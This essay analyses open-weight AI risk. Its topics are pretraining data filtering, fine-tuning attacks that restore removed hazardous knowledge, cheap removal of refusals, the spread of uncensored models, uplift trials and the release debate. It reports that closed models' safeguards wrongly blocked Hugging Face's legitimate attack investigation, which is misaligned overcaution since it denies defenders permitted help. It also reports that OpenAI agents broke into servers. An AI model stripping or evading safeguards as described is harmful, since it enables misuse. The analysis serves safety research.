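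The team left out the 405 WMDP biology questions that other models had answered from the options alone. It also ran a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. For this test, the team measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice. Guessing scores about 25% on either test.

| Training text | Hazardous, multiple choice | Hazardous, answers scored separately | General ability, average of four tests |
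|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder test, the model trained with the strong filter did no better than guessing. On multiple choice, the filter removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because general knowledge of biology is often enough to recognise a plausible option. General ability hardly changed, and differences of a point or two could easily be chance variation between training runs.

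These models were weak to begin with. To save money, the team stopped training the unfiltered model once it passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test, while the assistants in Dombrowski and colleagues' study scored up to 85%. The filter therefore had less knowledge to remove than it would have had in a strong model.

The filtered models also withstood further training much better than the unlearned ones. The team tested this by fine-tuning them on dual-use biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless text, which had defeated circuit breaking, did not restore any of the hazardous knowledge.

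But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the text these models saw in training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) conclude from the same experiment that 10,000 steps is roughly enough to recover what the filter removed. They estimate that such a run would cost less than $100 in computing.

An attacker also needs the right text, which may be a bigger obstacle than computing. Li and colleagues reported spending over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require substantial expert help, but adds that nobody knows how the effort spent on such data relates to the danger of the resulting model. If someone published a suitable dataset, everyone else would be spared most of this expense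 and work.

### When the model can look things up

A model can use information in its prompt even if it never learned that information in training. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that an AI model wrote from abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed even with the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood both fine-tuning and access to the abstract.

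The team points out that if a model can find hazardous information with a search tool, a person could search for it directly, so the model may add little. This argument is reasonable for a single fact on a public page, but less convincing when someone needs help choosing between sources, combining them or understanding them, which is where a novice is most likely to struggle. In OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, web browsing accounted for a good part of the improvement in biology. Evaluators who test a filtered model should therefore give its helpful-only version the search tools an attacker would have.

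Although he led the *Deep Ignorance* study, O'Brien similarly warns companies in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* against treating filtering as a robust solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models become more capable. An adequate safeguard would also have to stop the model from reasoning about hazardous material that a user supplies, and he thinks the science for this does not yet exist.

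*Deep Ignorance* also tested training models on false information about biological threats to make the truth harder to learn. It found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores. The paper suggests that any text that sounds biological may have helped the models exploit clues in the test questions.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published its own filtering experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in the same month, August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary text and the other on text without documents that a classifier had judged harmful. The filtering targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

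Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction in harmful capability. The score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8. Given the margins of error on the two scores, the reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%. With the earlier correction for guessing, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions and the filtered one about 8%. The experiment shows that a filter can remove some knowledge without a significant drop in performance on general knowledge, code or prose, but both models had little knowledge of the subject. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore what the filter removed.

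To compare classifiers, Chen and colleagues needed labelled examples, so they had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer WMDP questions and treated the answers as harmful documents. The classifier that did best on this test needed too much compute to run on the whole training text. When they used it to recheck documents flagged by a less compute-intensive classifier, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the model-written ones. A filter's accuracy on test documents is therefore a poor substitute for training a model on the filtered text and measuring what it knows.

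### Why halving the data may do so little

OpenAI's gpt-oss seems at first to contradict these results. OpenAI filtered hazardous content out of the model's pretraining text and also cut several biology datasets by about half. It had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues trained both models in the same way not to refuse, and expected o4-mini to do better on biology. It did not, and gpt-oss's biology results were in line with its general ability.

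This comparison is much weaker than one between models that differ only in their training data, because other differences between o4-mini and gpt-oss could have hidden a modest loss. But there is also good reason to expect halving the data to achieve little. Suppose 40 documents in the training text state a fact, and a model needs about ten to learn it. Halving the data leaves 20, so the model still learns the fact. Removing 95% leaves two, which is probably too few. Halving would eliminate only facts that appear in between 10 and 20 documents, and a test may contain few of those.

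Which documents are removed also matters. Cutting biology data in general removes textbooks as well as hazardous papers, while the *Deep Ignorance* filter aimed to remove nearly everything on one narrow subject. If OpenAI would otherwise have shown the model some texts more than once, halving the biology data might have removed repeated texts without removing any facts.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not gain much by continuing gpt-oss's pretraining on biology. That seems right for ordinary biology data, which OpenAI halved with no noticeable loss in the model's performance. It is much less certain for the hazardous text that a separate filter removed, because the comparison with o4-mini addressed only the halving.

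### Protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied filtering in protein language models. These models learn to predict the missing parts of protein sequences, much as ordinary language models predict words, and biologists use them to study how proteins behave. Developers usually release them with open weights, and some use filtering as their main safeguard.

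The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins. All the filtered models were worse at predicting viral sequences, and the loss was larger in bigger models, but their predictions for other proteins were almost the same. On a test of predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, going from the smallest size to the largest improved the filtered model only 36% as much as the unfiltered one, compared with 99% for other proteins.

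The results also suggest that which material is removed matters more than how much. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, which removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Yet in models with 650 million weights, the broadest filter's effect was only about 1.6 times as large. Much of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best.

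Fine-tuning on the missing sequences undid nearly all of this. Even for the largest model, fully recovering sequence prediction cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size and could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but that is an extrapolation well beyond 3 billion weights. Training on mutation data for harmless, non-viral proteins also recovered part of the lost ability on viral ones, although an unfiltered model given the same training still performed better.

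Scale AI took part in a study of Evo 2, an open DNA model whose developers had also filtered its training data, and reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers. It is hard to tell how much the filter achieved because, as Maiwald and colleagues note about other research on Evo 2, nobody knows how well the model would have performed without it. Their own study avoids this problem because every filtered model has an unfiltered counterpart.

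Several differences limit what the protein results can show about chatbots. Public databases label protein sequences by the organism they come from, so both a filter and someone who wants to restore the filtered data can find nearly all the relevant sequences. Hazardous knowledge in ordinary text is scattered through papers, forums and lecture notes, which makes it harder to remove but also harder to collect afterwards. The $80 estimate leaves out the cost of finding data. That is reasonable for proteins, but for a language model it could be most of the cost. A protein model can't read a paper that a user pastes into the prompt, so the study did not test the weakness that *Deep Ignorance* found. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they did not measure whether any of the models could help someone cause harm.

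Research on language models partly supports these findings. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained language models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They tested removing individual words and word fragments as well as whole documents. Filtering had a greater effect in larger models here too. With word-level filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document-level filtering.

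In the protein models, the share of the original training needed to restore sequence prediction grew with model size, which contradicts what Rathi and Radford found in language models. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether filtering will become more or less durable in the largest models.

O'Brien's pessimism about more capable models is consistent with the evidence on size. The scaling studies measure what a model knows without outside help, while O'Brien is also concerned with what it can work out from material in the prompt. A larger filtered model could know even less relative to its unfiltered counterpart and still be more dangerous because it can work out more from the prompt.

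### What filtering costs

The most obvious drawback is the loss of useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford's best models scored at about the level of guessing on two medical exams, and their answers to common health questions were ten times less likely to be correct. The experiment was meant to produce this gap, but a product with the same gap would be useless for health questions. A filter aimed at biological weapons would be much narrower, but it would still affect vaccine researchers, who need some of the same knowledge as weapons developers. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly damaged knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

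Classifier errors also cause filtering to discard harmless text. Suppose one document in a thousand is hazardous, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. In a million documents, it removes 950 hazardous ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so over nine-tenths of what it removes is harmless. It misses the other 50 hazardous documents, and a stricter threshold would catch more of them but discard even more harmless text.

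The documents a filter misses may have a disproportionate effect. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from scraps of it in otherwise English documents. One answer is to remove only the hazardous words and keep the rest of each document. In their experiments, this reduced medical knowledge as much as filtering whole documents did, and reduced knowledge of biology less.

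Developers can also let the model learn the hazardous material in a part of the network that they can later remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes such a method, which removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia with less damage to other knowledge than filtering the training data caused. Labelling errors also weakened this method less than they weakened filtering, because unlabelled biology text still mostly changed the part set aside for biology.

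Roland and colleagues built several removable modules into one model, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module removed, the model resisted fine-tuning on that subject about as well as a model that had never been trained on the data. A company could give vetted virologists the version with the virology module and everyone else the version without it. Supporting five versions this way took a fifth of the compute needed to train five separately filtered models. The method is much less useful to the developer of an open-weight model, who can't control who downloads which version and would have to leave the hazardous modules out of the release.

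Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, even though removing knowledge of a subject might leave a model unable to recognise requests it should refuse.

Filtering is least promising when the hazardous ability is a general skill. *Deep Ignorance* tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxicity, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. It suggests that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but fails for tendencies that need no precise knowledge, such as a willingness to write abuse.

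Computer hacking fits neither description well. Some of it depends on specialist facts, which a filter could remove, and Roland and colleagues did make their model worse at predicting the text of cybersecurity papers. But finding a weakness in a program also requires reading code, following its logic and testing what it does, and a model learns these skills from the same ordinary software that teaches it to program well. A developer who removed enough code to prevent hacking would also lose the model's usefulness as a programming assistant, including its ability to find and fix the same weaknesses.

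## What released weights add to the danger in practice

A developer that can't remove hacking skill from a good general model still has to decide whether to publish the weights. If it publishes them, attackers can use whatever abilities the model has. The added danger depends partly on how attackers use the model and partly on what they could already download.

### Which versions developers release

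A developer can publish the base model, the safety-trained assistant, or both. Arcee AI released two base checkpoints of Trinity Large, and the developers of Olmo and Qwen also publish base weights. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, recently released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company's safety account of the release, covers tests of the released models and of versions retrained to comply with harmful requests, but does not mention a base checkpoint.

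Keeping the base model private offers little protection if people can easily remove the assistant's refusals. Journalists at the Financial Times removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this kind of editing barely changed a model's accuracy. Most malicious users would probably prefer the edited assistant to the base model because it already follows instructions and has been trained to use tools.

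Some released assistants may need little editing before they can be misused. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 open and closed models from ten developers. On biology requests that a public assistant should decline, the models' behaviour varied by more than 90 percentage points. The oldest models date from 2022, so the range among current models may be narrower.

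Publishing the base model alongside the assistant would matter more if a developer found a way to make the assistant's refusals survive tampering. An attacker could then ignore the assistant and teach the base model to follow instructions. An and colleagues did this by training on answers alone. Data filtering doesn't have this weakness, because it affects the base model too. For now, publishing a base model probably matters more to researchers than to attackers, because researchers can use it to study what post-training changes.

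### How widely modified models circulate

In May 2026, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, listed over 6,000 models whose weights people had edited to stop them refusing requests, up from about 600 in 2024. These figures come from WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR. A later search reported in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* returned more than 8,000.

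A tenfold rise in listings doesn't mean a tenfold rise in users, because several people can edit the same assistant and each can upload it in several file formats. Editing has also become much easier, so listings could grow quickly even if demand did not. Noam Schwartz, the head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work once took a senior specialist at a leading AI company, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it.

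The maker of one program that automates the editing told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are his own claims. They average about 3,700 downloads per model, but the number of people downloading each model may be lower, because one person can download it to several computers and automated systems also download files.

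The numbers of listings and downloads do not measure harm. People use modified models for security research, for pornography and out of curiosity, and police may use them to simulate attacks. But a serious attacker may need only one copy, and people can share copies without a public website, so harm could rise even if downloads fell.

Evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal, because people run these models on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask. WXXI News describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended an editing program to someone planning scam calls. Neither case shows that the model gave correct help or that anyone acted on it.

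The record for image models is worse. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This material is harmful in itself, whereas someone who gets a weapons plan or malicious code from a language model still has to make it work. Widespread abuse of image models therefore doesn't show that open language models will cause harm at the same rate.

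Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a research centre on terrorism, told NPR that he worries less about the information these models provide than about the encouragement. He described edited models that responded to violent plans with cheerful enthusiasm, and feared the effect on someone with few other social contacts. The edited Qwen model that agreed with users' delusions gives his concern some support. Tests that only measure technical knowledge would not detect this risk.

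### Information and the rest of an attack

RAND, a policy research organisation, recently tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who worked on the study, said in a RAND interview that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, the most advanced available, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thought many capable actors could do it. She gave no scores or prices, so her account is qualitative and doesn't show how closely the models matched.

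*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that an earlier open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a biology test of practical know-how and troubleshooting. The best models, open and closed, came within five points of the estimated score for human experts. But gpt-oss did much worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so a near-expert score on one test doesn't show that a model can help as well as an expert could.

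Guerra also cautioned that getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long path to an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, facing technical, operational and motivational barriers along the way. In August 2026, she told Axios that AI was advancing very fast in biology but had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

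Help with only one stage of an attack can still raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Suppose an attack has five stages and an attacker has a 30% chance of completing each one, independently of the others. The chance of completing all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If a model raises the chance at one stage to 90%, the overall chance triples to about 0.73%, which is still very low. The increase would be larger if the model helped at several stages, and close to zero if another stage remained practically impossible.

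### The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial that tested whether language models help novices succeed in a laboratory. Some of the 153 participants worked with models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

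These percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the comparison depends on nine successes. A standard calculation gives a ratio of 0.79 between the two success rates, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have cut the success rate to around a fifth or nearly tripled it. If they had doubled it, a trial of this size would have had a little over a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

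More participants succeeded at individual tasks than at the whole sequence, and Hong and colleagues also estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a wide interval. This is compatible with the result for the whole sequence, since small improvements on individual tasks may not show up when hardly anyone finishes. If a project had four such tasks in a row, and the success rate on each rose 1.4-fold independently of the others, the chance of finishing would rise about 3.8-fold (1.4^4). The trial neither shows nor excludes an effect of that size on a longer project.

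Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, explain how to interpret a trial that finds no significant difference. They define uplift as

U = performance with the model / performance without it

where people without the model still have ordinary tools such as internet search. In a safety trial, they argue, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Researchers should therefore choose the smallest uplift that would worry them, recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it, and test whether the result rules it out. As an example, they suggest a fivefold uplift.

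By that standard, the trial is more reassuring than you would expect from its nine successes. With a fivefold uplift, about a third of the group with models would have finished, and the trial would almost certainly have detected that. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on this sequence for novices using mid-2025 models, but hardly any evidence against a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people had access to the model.

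The result also contrasts with Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, in which people with the model scored about 2.5 times as high on written plans as people without it. The two trials used different participants and tasks, so the difference doesn't prove that better plans fail in the laboratory. But the contrast is a good reason not to treat a plan's score as a measure of what someone could make.

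How far the trial applies to helpful-only models depends on whether the participants' models had active safeguards. If they did, the 5.2% figure partly reflects those safeguards and would be a poor guide to the worst case. If the safeguards were off, the figure applies more directly to helpful-only models of the same generation. The participants' skill at asking questions and following advice would still limit their success, and so might any refusals left in the models.

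Newer models are a separate problem because, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, human trials can take months and models change much faster. They propose using trial results from older models to work out how benchmark scores predict uplift, and keeping new human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. That would need many trials with comparable methods. With only one randomised laboratory trial, researchers can't tell how a ten-point gain on a biology benchmark would affect success in the laboratory.

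### The dispute over release

The main argument against releasing the weights of very capable models is that nobody can take them back. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. After outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to the closed GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

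The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. People misuse closed models in the same way, then, but if Claude had been an open-weight model, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and would probably never have known about the misuse.

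These concerns grow as open models catch up. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are 6 to 12 months behind closed ones. Developers of closed models have warned that their models are approaching dangerous levels of capability. If the estimates and warnings are right, open models could reach those levels soon afterwards. *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that within a day overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular test of web programming. Moonshot says that K3 still trails the top closed models overall. A lead in web programming is also weak evidence about biology, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

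The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some time. If a closed model can find weaknesses in software, companies can use it to repair their own systems before attackers get an open model with the same skill. Extra time helps less in biology, because nobody can fix people's vulnerability to a disease the way they can fix a flaw in software.

Supporters of open weights object to giving a few companies control over who may use capable AI. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They accepted that these models have "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. They also said that openness increases transparency and helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and days later its chief executive,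 Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He wrote that they were at least as likely to make it harder.

Both positions fit the companies' commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Governments have interests too. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source". A restriction in one country would hold back that country's developers, while users everywhere could still download models from another. Competition is therefore a strong objection to one country acting alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that covers all the leading developers.

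Supporters of open weights got their best example from an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the investigation as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then used open-weight models instead. One of these was GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

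This is good evidence that refusals and filters can hurt a defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for releasing weights, because a capable closed model without those restrictions might also have given Hugging Face the help it needed. Anthropic already gives vetted partners a less restricted model, Mythos 5. But vetting takes time, and few victims know in advance that they will need such a model. An open-weight model also lets an organisation investigate without sending evidence of the attack to another company.

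Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues from the incident that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Who is right probably depends on the defender. A software company with a security team can act on a new warning quickly, while a hospital may have to keep using old equipment that is hard to repair.

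The research case for releasing weights is stronger. Thinking Machines argues that discoveries about how refusal works inside models depended on open weights. Developers could give selected researchers private access to closed models, but the researchers would then depend on the developer's permission. The UK AI Security Institute was unable to get Mythos 5.1 before its release, which shows how easily such an arrangement can fail.

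*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on an online forum, estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons might cause 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty. The author still thinks the benefits would probably be greater, mainly because open models could reduce the later risk of humans losing control of AI. But because of the expected deaths and the uncertainty of those benefits, the author would not actively campaign for release. The estimates of harm and benefit are both judgements, and a fairly small change in either could reverse the comparison. Most participants in the dispute instead expect the danger to stay small or see it as a reason not to release.

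### Opening access in stages

As a compromise, Thinking Machines proposes releasing a model in stages. A developer would first let selected defenders send requests to the model to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internals. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. At each stage, the developer would look for signs of misuse and could stop if the evidence was bad.

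The main advantage of releasing a model in stages is that every stage before the last is reversible. Fine-tuning on the developer's servers allows more misuse than sending requests, but the developer can still monitor users and remove their access. Thinking Machines sells such a fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, though that doesn't make the reasoning wrong. It has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would stop a release. Without such criteria, a developer under commercial pressure could move through the stages on a fixed schedule, regardless of the evidence.

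Staged release also works best for a developer that is ahead. Delaying a new model's weights gives defenders little extra time if an equally capable open model is already available. The delay could be valuable if the new model is well ahead, but rivals may catch up in the meantime and release their weights first.

### Testing the claims about marginal risk

Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling mainly on an argument about marginal risk. It tested the models itself, had four outside organisations examine Inkling, and retrained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. On weapons and hacking tests, these helpful-only versions performed about as well as existing open models and gave no new uplift. Removing the refusals also did not reveal much greater capability.

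That last finding could mean that the models lacked the dangerous skills, or that the original versions had seldom refused the test questions, as happened with gpt-oss in OpenAI's hacking tests. Thinking Machines calls its study an attempt to elicit "worst-case capabilities", but it describes training the models only to comply. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning also trained models to get better at biology and hacking.

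Thinking Machines says that matching existing models is important but not sufficient, and that it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. This is sensible because a model with the same score can reach more people if it runs on cheaper hardware or is easier to customise.

A developer that compares its model only with the best existing open model can miss a gradual rise in danger. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a hazardous test, the dangerous level is 70, and every new release beats the last by 4 points. Each developer can truthfully claim to have added little, yet the fifth release reaches 70. Wallace and colleagues warned of this, and comparing each model with the last can't prevent it unless developers also measure every model against a fixed limit.

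For an open-weight model, the limit should also be lower. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging a model by what a well-resourced person could get out of it through fine-tuning, not by its score at release. If attackers could add 10 points in the example, the limit would be 60. The third release scored 62, so it would be too dangerous even though that score is 8 points below the dangerous level.

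Critics of release can also misjudge marginal risk. A mistaken release does more harm because it can't be undone, but that doesn't show that the release adds danger. If three equally capable models are already available, a fourth may give attackers almost nothing new. And if a rival would publish a similar model six months later, the first release mainly makes the danger arrive sooner. On the forum post's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, six months would mean about 50,000 extra deaths in expectation, which is terrible but far fewer than a permanent increase would cause. The argument is less reassuring when every developer expects another to release first, because each may then release a model that none would have released if it expected the others to hold back.

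Casper and colleagues acknowledge in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear how much extra risk open models pose compared with closed ones. Guerra points out that closed models can also be tampered with, and a user who gets past their safeguards may reach a more capable system than any open one. But the developer may notice and close the account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models.

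Better testing would settle some of this, but few developers of open-weight models do enough of it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. Most developers who claim that their release adds little risk have therefore not published the tests needed to check this.
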